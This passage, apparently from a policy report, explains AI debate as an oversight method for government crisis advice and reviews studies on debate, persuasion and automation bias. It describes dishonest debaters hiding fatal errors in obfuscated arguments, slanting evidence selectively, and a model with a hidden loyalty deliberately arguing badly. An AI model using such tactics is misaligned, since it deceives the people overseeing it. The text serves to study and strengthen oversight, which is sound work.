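Officials are most likely to skip further checks when the advisers all agree, because a unanimous answer doesn't prompt them to look further. The check can be short. In the border case, an official reads the advisers' reasons and finds that all three cite the message about Friday. The official runs the question again without the message, and asks the intelligence service how it obtained the message and whether the neighbour could have known that someone was listening. If the forecasts barely change, the consensus does not depend on that message, though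 the advisers may still share a mistaken assumption. If the forecasts rise above the leader's threshold, the leader should not stand down because of the consensus until someone has checked the message.

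## Running a debate between models

A debate gives the leader an argument for the opposing answer, which a panel doesn't do when all its advisers agree. In the border case, one model would argue before a judge that the neighbour will attack within thirty days, and the other would argue that it won't, regardless of the answer each gave when officials asked it alone.

### The procedure

The steps below mostly follow the method in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), with some additions for government use.

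1. Write two answers that cannot both be true and assign one to each model, which has to defend it to the end.
2. Ask the judge which answer seems right, and how confident they are, before they read anything. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the debate changed their mind.
3. Have both models write an opening statement at the same time, so that neither sees the other's. Carro and colleagues allowed 100 words. They avoided taking turns because earlier work had found that judges favour the second speaker.
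4. Show each model the other's opening and have both write a rebuttal, again at the same time. Then repeat this once.
5. Require a quotation from the file for every factual claim, and check that the quotations are genuine.
6. Show half of the judges the two sides in the opposite order.
7. Ask the judge for an answer, a level of confidence and the point that decided it, so that analysts can check that point.

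Irving, Christiano and Amodei's original proposal, *AI safety via debate* (2018), lets the debaters choose their own answers, and even choose the same one, so that no model has to defend a falsehood. But a leader who wants to hear the case for an attack may have to assign a model to argue it.

Making each model commit to an answer at the start also matters. In a small experiment by Irving and colleagues, two programs saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing six of its pixels to a judge program. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. The honest program won 88.9% of the time when its opponent had to name a false digit at the start, but 74.4% when any wrong digit counted as a win for the opponent. When the six pixels were chosen at random instead, the judge recognised only 59.4% of the digits.

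Debate cannot work if the models can invent evidence, but a busy judge may check only some of the quotations. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, analyse such checks when the person doing them also makes mistakes. If one of twenty quotations is false, checking five at random has only a 25% chance of finding it. Checking all twenty would find it, but if the judge wrongly rejects 2% of genuine quotations, an honest argument has a 33% chance of failing at least one check (1 − 0.98²⁰). Someone should therefore recheck any quotation that fails before the judge rejects the argument.

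### Following one disputed step

Irving and colleagues claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a judge could settle a question too large to examine in full by following the debaters to a single point of disagreement.

Suppose one debater says that 1,024 satellite images show 40,000 troops, while the other says 14,000. The judge doesn't have time to look at all the images. Each debater gives separate counts for the first 512 images and the last 512. Since their totals differ, they must disagree about at least one half, so they divide that half again. After ten steps they are arguing about one image, and the judge can count the tents. An honest debater is right about every image, so a dishonest opponent loses whichever image they end on.

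Irving and colleagues describe the gain using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they require. A judge who can only check a finished proof can settle problems in a class called NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle problems in PSPACE, a class that includes finding the best move in a game of Go with a limited number of turns.

The result assumes that both debaters argue perfectly and that the judge decides the last step correctly. In practice, the debaters need to be about equally strong, because a much stronger one could tell lies its opponent can't refute. The judge also has to understand how the parts combine, which is easy when the parts are counts to be added.

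Checking a forecast one step at a time can mislead a judge. Irving and colleagues point out that their halving method fails for processes that involve chance, because a dishonest debater can choose an unlikely path made of plausible steps. For example, a debater might describe ten steps to war, each 70% likely once the previous one has happened. The judge would find every step believable, but the chance of all ten is only about 3%.

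### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update*, Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano describe another difficulty, which they found when they tested debate with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano had no solution at the time.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate this with a debate about a huge number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, splits the possible factors into ranges and says none of the ranges contains a factor. The honest debater knows this is false for at least one range but cannot say which, so it loses. In the border case,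 a model could divide the claim "these troops are on exercise" into 200 claims about individual units, leaving its opponent sure that something is wrong but unable to point to it.

One solution is to make the debaters write out the whole argument in a form people can check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proves that under these rules the debater with the correct answer can expect to do better, even with limited computing power. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that the full argument may be far too long to write.

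Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose changing the debaters' roles instead. A prover divides its argument into claims, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then challenges one claim's probability as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim until a person can judge it.

Suppose the prover makes ten claims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover challenges one of these estimates at random as too low, it gains 0.1 if the claim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if the claim is false. On average it gains nothing, so hiding the error doesn't help it.

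This protection can make a correct argument lose. Small doubts about each of ten claims can add up to a large doubt about a conclusion that needs all ten. The proof therefore guarantees success only for **stable** arguments, whose conclusions change little when the probabilities of individual claims change slightly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. Even if one-sixth of all the studies were flawed, the majority would still not be against the drug. An argument from many separate signs of an exercise could be stable in this way, unlike a chain of ten deductions.

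The method rejects even a true claim if the prover has no stable argument for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this erring on the side of safety, but if the true claim is that an attack is coming, rejecting it could leave the leader's country unprepared.

The method's guarantee is also purely mathematical. It applies to questions whose answers have a checkable proof, and there may be no such proof of what a neighbour intends. An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error, which the July 2026 version corrects.

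### Why hidden texts made debate look better

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an assigned answer and the judge may question that model. As Carro and colleagues recount, Julian Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that judges did better with debate when the debaters could read a text that the judges could not. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models also helped weaker AI judges in this set-up. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that on tasks without hidden information, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

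When the judge cannot see the text, debaters help just by quoting the relevant passages. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can read the passage, which suggests that some of the gain came from finding evidence rather than from checking arguments. A head of government with ten minutes to spare is in much the same position as the judges who could not see the text, and would probably gain more from a debate than an analyst who has read the whole border file.

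### What happened with 507 human judges

In an October 2026 study, Carro and colleagues analysed judgements by 507 people recruited online. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated pairs of statements, one arguing for the true statement and the other for the false one. The statements covered ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. One pair was about whether the consultancy McKinsey expects thousands of working quantum computers by 2030 or only the first one. About half of the judges began with a mistaken general belief about the subject.

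| What the judges did | Number | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Questioned a single consultant | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate, then judged a related claim | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Majority vote after a debate | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 72 groups of three | 45.8% | 65.3% |

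The gains from reading a debate and from the two kinds of vote were statistically significant (*p* = 0.028 for each). The apparent gain on related claims was not, so it is unclear whether the judges learned anything they could apply to other claims.

The improvement after debate looks real, because 19 of the 92 judges changed from the wrong answer to the right one and only four changed the other way. With a consultant, 16 judges changed to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. But the debate group started ten points lower, which left it more room to improve. On final answers alone, debate is ahead by about nine points, with a 95% interval from roughly −6 to +24. The debate group's final accuracy of 57.6% is also not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

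Consultancy also raised the judges' average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without making them more accurate. A leader who asks one model to make the case for standing down could become more confident without making a better decision. After a debate, confidence rose less, from 58 to 68, and gave some indication of who was right. In a larger pool of people who had read debates, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 74.0% of those whose confidence was at least 75.

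The voting results should be read with caution because the groups never met. Carro and colleagues combined the answers of people who had separately read the same debate. Majority votes were right 62.5% of the time, close to the 61.3% for individuals in an overlapping pool, so most of the gain seems to have come from reading the debate. Three independent judges who were each right 61.3% of the time would reach about 67% by majority vote. Judges who read the same debate may have been misled by the same arguments, but 72 groups are too few to tell.

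### Mixed results with AI judges

Carro and colleagues also had language models judge the debates. The table shows models that had received no instructions about what to believe.

| AI judge | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

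Only GPT-5.2's gain and the loss by Gemma, a small open model, were statistically significant. Most of the models probably knew many of the facts already, so they had little to learn from a debate and could be talked out of correct answers. This would be less of a problem for questions about next month's troop movements, which no model can have learned about in training. So the experiment doesn't show that AI judges would be useless in the border case, but it gives no reason to trust an untested one.

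When the researchers instructed the models to hold a true or a false general belief, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%, but barely changed GPT-5.2's. The researchers also told the models to revise the belief if the debate gave them strong reasons to, so the results may partly reflect how each model handled conflicting instructions.

### Judges with strong beliefs about COVID-19

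In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject on which people had strong views, COVID-19. They recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about it and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. GPT-4o played both debaters and the consultant, and the judges could ask questions.

Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Judges with mainstream beliefs were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For sceptics the difference was 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant. After debate, sceptics' accuracy rose about as much as mainstream judges' did, but it also rose after consultancy.

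The consultant had to argue for the wrong answer about half of the time, so consultancy is a poor stand-in for a government adviser that normally says what it thinks most likely. We can calculate from Rahman and colleagues' figures that judges were right about 84% of the time when the consultant argued for the truth and 37% when it argued for a falsehood. If judges responded in the same way to a consultant that chose its own side, it would need to choose correctly about 70% of the time for them to be right as often as they were with debate (70.1%). The more accurate the adviser already is, the less a leader should expect to gain from replacing its advice with a debate.

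Rahman and colleagues also tested AI judges. Those told to imitate specific people and their beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after debate, compared with 69.8% for those without such instructions. In Carro and colleagues' study, where half of the assigned beliefs were false, the commercial models did worse with an assigned belief (51% to 61%) than without one (79% to 96%).

### Weak judges scoring stronger models

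A May 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues avoided the problem of the forced consultant. In its debate version, a strong model answers a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a critic decides for itself whether to agree, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is correct. In the consultancy version, the strong model defends its answer without a critic.

The researchers tested five pairs of strong and weak models and scored how well the judge recognised both right and wrong answers. Adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points out of 100 for three pairs and made no real difference for the other two. In those three pairs, the judge approved wrong answers less often.

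Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge alone at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarising them. In one unsuccessful pair, OpenAI's gpt-oss models, reviewers found that the judge had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and the two conditions always held or failed together, so their effects can't be separated.

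The critic's first statement accounted for almost all of the benefit. In the successful pairs, removing the later rebuttals left the verdict unchanged in 94% to 99% of cases. A government with only an hour could therefore ask for just an answer, one independent critique and a verdict. But rebuttals may matter more for intelligence than for code, because a critic's objection to a program can be tested by running it, while an objection to an interpretation of the neighbour's motives often needs a reply.

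### Choosing the debaters

All three studies used the same model on both sides. Irving and colleagues recommend this because it makes the debaters equally strong, but it also means both sides have the same gaps in their knowledge. If the model has a hidden loyalty to a country, both debaters share it, and the one assigned to argue against that country might deliberately argue badly.

Models from different developers are more likely to notice each other's mistakes, to the extent that their errors differ. But one model may be more persuasive than the other. Officials can test for this by running the debate twice and swapping the models' sides the second time. Suppose Claude first argues for an attack and GPT against it, and then they switch. If the judge decides against an attack both times, the verdict does not depend on which model argued which side. If the judge sides with Claude both times,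 Claude probably won because it is the better debater.

For the border case, models from two developers seem the better choice when officials have time for both debates, because a shared mistake is a greater risk to a leader than an uneven contest that the exchange would reveal. This is a judgement about the risks that the three studies did not test.

### Choosing the judges

The evidence favours a human judge for the final verdict. People improved in both studies that tested them, while results for AI judges varied by model. An AI judge may also reward the debater whose mistakes resemble its own. It is cheaper and faster, so it could screen many debates and refer to a person those where its verdict changes with the order of the arguments. Before relying on it, officials should use past questions to check whether Elasky and colleagues' two conditions hold.

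If several people are available, they should judge separately and vote. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, a discussion after the debate left human accuracy almost unchanged, at 62.2% compared with 63.0% before it.

Discussion between copies of one AI model looks riskier than discussion between different models. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, while those in a mistaken minority switched to the right one 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed models, the rates were 11.1% and 27.8% respectively. The mixed panels also had different assigned personalities, so the mixture of models may not be the only reason for the difference.

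### When both debaters accept a false premise

A debate examines only what the debaters dispute. In the satellite example, if both give the same wrong count for an image, the debate never examines that image. The theory assumes that an honest debater can recognise a false step, but that assumption fails when both models have learned the same falsehood.

Assigning sides can help expose a false claim if the claim favours one side. Suppose both models accept the intercepted message that the troops will go home on Friday. The message suggests that the troops are on an exercise, so the model assigned to argue that they are preparing an attack has a reason to challenge it anyway. That model might argue that the neighbour had no good reason to send the message over a channel that others could read. A panel of the same two models, without assigned sides, would probably have accepted the message and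 agreed.

The danger is greater when the premise helps neither side, or when both sides need it. Both models might assume that the neighbour's government controls the troops, and argue only about what it has ordered. If a general is acting alone, both cases rest on a mistake. The model arguing for an attack has little reason to raise this possibility, because it would have to abandon its own account of the government's plans. The judge reads two well-argued cases and may mistake their shared assumption for an established fact.

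The wording of the question can have the same effect. If officials ask whether the build-up is an exercise or preparation for an attack, neither debater has a reason to suggest that the neighbour only wants to intimidate, because a debater can't win under the usual rules by showing that both answers are wrong.

Elasky and colleagues report something similar on their logic puzzles, where most errors came from accepting the first model's framing of the problem. Their critic was free to disagree, so that freedom is not enough to make a model question the framing. But the puzzles had no planted false premises, so the study cannot show how often a debate would miss one.

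To find premises that both models share, officials can ask each model after the debate to list the claims it accepts from its opponent's case. Someone then compares the lists with the transcript to find assumptions that neither model mentioned. A model from a third developer attacks only these shared premises, and can argue that both answers are wrong. An analyst should also check any premise that would change the decision if it were false, because the third model may share it.

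In the border case, the list might contain "the government controls the troops" and "the message about Friday is genuine". The intelligence service can look for signs that the general is ignoring orders and check how the service obtained the message. If it cannot confirm a premise, officials can repeat the debate with instructions to assume the premise is false. If the verdict changes, it depends on an unconfirmed premise, and the leader needs to know this before standing down.

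## Judging a debate when no correct answer is known

The experiments on debate used questions with known answers, so Carro and colleagues could count how many of their 507 judges ended up with the right statement. Nobody can score a verdict on "Should we mobilise?" this way, even years later, so a government can't measure whether debates improve its leader's decisions or only make the leader more confident. It can't fully test the debaters either. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helps when it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, which can be measured only on questions with known answers.

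The debaters may not know the answer themselves. The hope behind debate is that a lie is easier to refute than to tell, but a debater that can't know it is wrong isn't lying. No model knows what the neighbour's government has decided, so a model arguing that the troops are on exercise could be mistaken and still argue as well as its opponent. The debate can at most show which answer the evidence in the file supports.

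Some disputes are also about values. If two debaters agree on every fact and forecast but not on how much risk to accept, there may be no false step in either argument for the judge to find.

### Debates on subjective questions

An earlier study by the same group, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), tested debate on questions without correct answers. The group collected 300 questions, most of them moral dilemmas. They asked four models each question five times and took each model's most common answer as its prior position. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which at least one model changed its answer, which left 145. The results therefore apply to questions on which the models have stable positions, and a close decision about mobilising might not have passed this filter.

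The models, which included OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, then debated each other, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge. All four debaters were more persuasive when they argued for their own position. The researchers take this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

Another possible explanation is that Haiku favoured the side it already agreed with. In about 85% of its judgements, it chose the same side of a question whichever models were arguing. If the debaters and the judge held mostly the same moral views, each debater would seem more persuasive when arguing for its own view because Haiku already shared it. The researchers think Haiku's existing views played a substantial role, but they did not measure them. In the border case, a shared reluctance to mobilise could decide the debate in the same way, and the leader would think the better argument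 had won.

The apparent quality of a model's argument is a poor guide to which position the model holds. GPT-5 compared arguments that the same model had made for and against its own position, but was not told which were which. It rated the arguments against the model's position as clearer, more relevant and containing more evidence.

In some of the debates, one model could choose its side after reading a description of the judge, which the researchers had written to conflict with the model's position. The models often switched to the side this judge would probably like, but rarely switched without a description. This is another reason to assign the sides and leave out the leader's view.

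This study also found the bias towards second speakers that led the group not to have debaters take turns in its 2026 experiment. The second speaker, who can answer everything the first has said and has the last word, won more often than chance would explain in every pairing except o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Officials who let the debaters take turns can detect this bias only by running the debate again with the other side opening, because they have no answer key to check the verdicts against.

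### When the judge has already seen the advice

The leader will often know what the AI adviser recommended before the debate begins. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied how this affects judges. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each participant saw GPT-4's answer, knowing it was usually right, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes.

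The research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when that answer was wrong. Their final answers were right about 74% of the time, no better than GPT-4's 75%. Recchia and colleagues suspect that finding support for one part of an answer made participants more confident in all of it. Ten other people who never saw GPT-4's answers were right 73% of the time, so seeing them brought little or no benefit, although ten is a very small group.

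Reading arguments for both sides gave people some protection against the model's mistakes. In a separate experiment with 192 people, half of the participants read a model's arguments for each of two answers before questioning the model. They were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the questions the model got wrong, however, the people who had read both sides were clearly more accurate. Their overall Brier score was worse (0.376 against 0.329), because the model is right three times in four and trusting it usually gives the correct answer.

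A leader should therefore read the debate before seeing the adviser's 85%, if possible. The benefit will probably be smaller for a leader who has already decided. Carro and colleagues found in their 2026 experiment that debate helped judges more when they started with less confidence.

### Persuasion and selective evidence

Without an answer key, a judge will find it hard to tell a sound argument from a persuasive one, and language models are very persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to change British adults' views on ten policy issues in written conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had prepared for about eight hours. They moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more.

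The AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote about 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted how far people moved (*R*² = 0.89) better than the number of accurate claims did (0.75). People's sense that the persuader had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of claims that were inaccurate.

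These conversations had no opponent, so they resemble consultancy more than debate. In a debate, two equally strong debaters should partly offset each other's influence. But a leader acting as judge may reward the side that makes more claims, and probably won't spot the false ones. Officials can give both sides the same word limit and at most five factual claims each, and have staff check those claims before the leader reads them. The same limits should apply when a human analyst argues against a model.

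The participants were paid volunteers, and a head of government may be harder to persuade. Among the people Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, but that does not help a leader who has to decide within days.

Even when every claim is checked, debaters can still choose which facts to mention. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. One side can prove that it is, using only accurate evidence chosen to also suggest neglected maintenance. The judge reaches the correct verdict but also forms an opinion about who is to blame, which nobody debated.

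In the border case, the model arguing for waiting could truthfully say that the last three spring exercises ended peacefully, and leave out that none involved more than 10,000 troops. Pointing out the omission would help its opponent win the debate. But if the model arguing for mobilisation chooses evidence that makes the neighbour's president look personally responsible, objecting would do little to help its opponent, because the president's role doesn't affect who wins. The leader may then rule out a phone call to the president that could have ended the crisis.

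In a mathematical model of debate, Holland and colleagues show that a debater can slant many estimates, each too slightly to lose the debate, and that together these slants can reveal a good deal about a question outside it. They propose letting the opponent challenge the average slant over many statements. Random errors shrink in an average, so checking 100 statements together can expose a slant about a tenth as large as the smallest that checking one statement can expose. They have not tested this on language models. Officials could try a rougher version by listing the important facts each side left out and checking whether they all favor the same conclusion.

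### Substitutes for an answer key

A government can still learn something about whether its debates work, for example by **breaking the dispute into claims that somebody can check**. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had models resolve their differences step by step instead of competing. The weakest judges did 6.3% better with this method than with debate, but two stronger groups of judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse, perhaps because they could learn more from the conflict.

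Checking the individual facts in an answer does not necessarily make the final answer more accurate. Recchia and colleagues built a system that split a model's answer into single facts, checked each by web search and then chose an answer. It was no more accurate than asking the model directly. On strategic questions, the most important claim, what a neighbour intends, is also likely to go unchecked.

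Officials can also **score linked forecasts**, which are forecasts of events that would turn out differently depending on which side is right. The judge might estimate, before and after the debate, the chance that the neighbour moves blood supplies to the border by Thursday. If debates usually move such estimates towards what happens, they are probably doing some good. But one crisis supplies too few forecasts to tell. Suppose debates move 60% of the judge's estimates in the right direction. With 20 forecasts, that is 12, and useless debates would do at least as well by luck 25% of the time. With 100 forecasts, that chance falls to 3%, but collecting that many could take years. Even a judge who forecasts blood supplies well may misjudge whether to mobilise.

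**Replaying historical decisions** gives quicker results if the models don't recognise the case. Unpublished cases from a government's own archives are the best candidates. Testers can change the names, ask each model which event the file resembles, and drop any case that a model identifies. They can also change one decisive fact, such as whether the troops carried live ammunition. If a model's forecast doesn't change, it may be remembering the outcome. But a model can be influenced by a case that it fails to name, and disguising a file may remove details that mattered at the time. The outcome is also an imperfect measure of good advice, because a reckless decision sometimes ends well.

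The last substitute is to **have experts rate the debate**. Before reading anything the models wrote, several experts separately list the considerations they think matter most. They then mark which ones the debate raised and whether it answered the main objection to each. This measures whether the leader heard the important points, even when nobody can say who should have won. However, a debate can cover every point on the list and still mislead the judge about how much each one matters. The experts may also share a blind spot, so they should credit good points that none of them listed.

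Replacing the experts with AI raters would be cheaper but risky. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which a scoring model called Jev was confidently wrong. In 82 of them, the median score from three language models was wrong in the same way.

### The border case as a debate

Suppose one model argues for mobilising now and another argues for waiting. Their arguments come down to seven disputes.

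| Dispute | Who or what can settle it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Do the satellite images show field hospitals? | Image analysts | Within hours |
| Did earlier exercises include field hospitals? | Military archives | Within a day |
| Will the neighbour move blood supplies to the border? | Events, if the intelligence service can observe them | By Thursday |
| Is the message that the troops go home on Friday genuine? | The intelligence service, if it can trace the source | Perhaps too late |
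| Has the neighbour decided to attack? | Nobody, so the leader gets a range of probabilities | Perhaps years later |
| Would mobilising provoke an attack or deter one? | Nobody, so the leader has to judge | Never cleanly |
| How much risk is acceptable to avoid the cost of mobilising? | The leader | Before deciding |

The analysts confirm that the field hospitals exist, but the archives show that two of the last three exercises also had them. The hospitals are therefore weak evidence, and the estimated chance of attack stays at 15%.

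Before Thursday, both debaters have to commit to how likely blood supplies are to appear if an attack is coming and if it is an exercise. Suppose they agree on 60% for an attack and 10% for an exercise. If the supplies appear, the chance of attack rises from 15% to 0.15 × 0.6 / (0.15 × 0.6 + 0.85 × 0.1), or 51%. If they do not, it falls to 7%. If the debaters disagree about these figures, officials can do the calculation with both sets and see whether the decision changes.

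The leader must judge the dispute about provocation, but a calculation can show how much it affects the decision. Suppose mobilising itself does 1 unit of harm, and an attack would do 50 units if the country were unprepared and 30 if it were ready. Let *p* be the chance of attack without mobilising and *d* the amount that mobilising adds to it. The expected harm is 50*p* from waiting and 1 + 30(*p* + *d*) from mobilising, so mobilising is better when 20*p* is greater than 1 + 30*d*.

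| Situation | Chance of attack if the country waits | Mobilise unless doing so would add more than |
|---|---|---|
| Before Thursday | 15% | 6.7 percentage points |
| Blood supplies appear | 51% | 31 points |
| No blood supplies by Thursday | 7% | 1.5 points |

How much each loss counts in this sum is partly a value judgement, so the leader has to make that judgement or at least approve it. The debaters may make this difficult. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Rich, Differently Organized*, compared AI-generated debates on 60 topics with debates from Chinese competitions, using a list of ten basic values such as security, tradition and care for others. The AI debates often appealed to as many values as the human ones or more, but individual AI speeches focused less on any one value. If a speech invokes safety, peace, prosperity and national honour together, the leader can't tell from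 it which of them the recommendation would sacrifice. Officials should make each debater name the main thing its side would give up.

A leader who thinks that mobilising would add about five percentage points to the chance of attack should mobilise if the decision has to be made today. If the decision can wait until Thursday, the same leader should mobilise only if the blood supplies appear. The military staff can say whether there is time to wait, because they know how long mobilising takes.

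## Getting an independent judgement from human analysts

After a panel or debate, officials often send a disputed claim to human analysts. Suppose an analyst in the border case would estimate a 55% chance of an exercise from the evidence alone. She reads the AI adviser's memo first, sees its estimate of 85%, and reports 70%. The leader now has two opinions that favour an exercise and differ by only 15 points, and doesn't know that they would have differed by 30 if the analyst hadn't seen the memo.

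Anchoring can pull even a careful analyst towards the AI's estimate. If that estimate is 85%, she starts from there and adjusts too little. Automation bias leads people to stop looking for evidence too soon. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they overlook signs of an error or assume that the system's judgement is better than their own. Fear of blame may strengthen both biases, because an analyst who is wrong after contradicting the AI may be blamed more than one who is wrong after agreeing with it. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) cites research on bail decisions in which an algorithm's recommendations affected judges' attitudes to risk.

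### What the analyst's answer is worth after she has seen the AI's

Researchers measure this influence with the weight of advice, which is the distance someone moved towards the advice divided by the distance they could have moved. The analyst moved 15 points out of a possible 30, so her weight of advice is 0.5.

Now suppose that the analyst's own error and the AI's error are independent and equally variable, and that she puts weight *w* on the AI's answer. Her final error is (1 − *w*) times her own error plus *w* times the AI's. Its correlation with the AI's error is then:

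*w* / √((1 − *w*)² + *w*²)

If several analysts read the same memo, their errors also become correlated with each other, as happens when advisers share documents. The correlation is *w*² / ((1 − *w*)² + *w*²), and the last column below gives the resulting effective number of votes.

| Weight on the AI's answer | Analyst's final figure | Correlation with the AI's error | Effective votes from five such analysts |
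|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 0 | 5.0 |
| 0.3 | 64% | 0.39 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 0.71 | 1.7 |
| 0.7 | 76% | 0.92 | 1.1 |

The real correlations will be higher if the analysts' own errors already resemble the model's.

The analyst is right to take the AI's answer into account, but doing so makes her own answer a worse check on the AI. If she and the AI are equally good, giving its answer half the weight halves the variance of her error, which is the best she can do. A leader who then averages her answer with the AI's counts the AI twice. The AI's answer gets 75% of the weight, and the error variance of the average is 0.625 times that of a single adviser, compared with 0.5 times if she had never seen the memo.

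*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that people typically move their estimates about 30% of the way towards advice. It cites an average of about 45% for advice from algorithms in one study, and 54% for family doctors using AI to assess cancer risk.

In one experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then did so again two weeks later with an AI's estimates on the screen. In a statistical model of the second estimates, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55. When the experts had only ten seconds per image, the weights were 0.48 and 0.50. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

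These weights probably overstate the AI's influence, because no group repeated the task without the AI. The experts and the AI were estimating the same true percentage, so an expert who guessed too low the first time would tend to move towards the AI's figure on a second try, even without seeing it.

The AI made the experts more accurate overall. Without a time limit, their average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. But in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, an expert switched from the right side of an important diagnostic threshold to the wrong side, agreeing with the AI. In 29 others, the AI moved a mistaken expert to the right side.

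### Are military analysts more resistant?

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. Some participants were told that the adviser had been tested extensively, and others that testing was still under way.

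The main analysis used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer recommended by the AI in 3.9% of rounds with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0%. In the rounds where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

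Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the public hardly reacted to the description. Whether the advice came from an AI or a human made little difference to the cadets.

The cadets may have resisted bad advice partly because they were better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, little better than guessing. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the cadets' advantage, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. The cadets also answered in 2025, after ChatGPT had made AI's mistakes familiar, while the public answered in 2022.

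Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice from the AI equally often, in about 45% of rounds. This figure is doubtful because the analysis seems to count cadets who already agreed with the AI as having rejected its advice. Each cadet had five easier rounds, about 44% of them with AI advice, which makes about 520 advised rounds in total. The analysis covers 516 rounds, but random advice should have contradicted the cadet in only about half of them.

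The public sample came from a 2024 study by Horowitz and Kahn, which gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. Kahn and colleagues describe over-reliance in that study as following a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they know. That pattern would favour the cadets, who knew more about AI than the public. But in the 2026 comparison, a participant's background in AI did not predict mistakes, so the reason for the cadets' advantage remains unclear.

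Other research suggests that experts resist bad advice better than the public does. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without, all of which had tested experts on tasks from their own field. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, tutors who saw a wrong AI label were wrong 66% of the time, compared with 76% for people recruited online. But both groups did worse than people who saw no AI suggestion.

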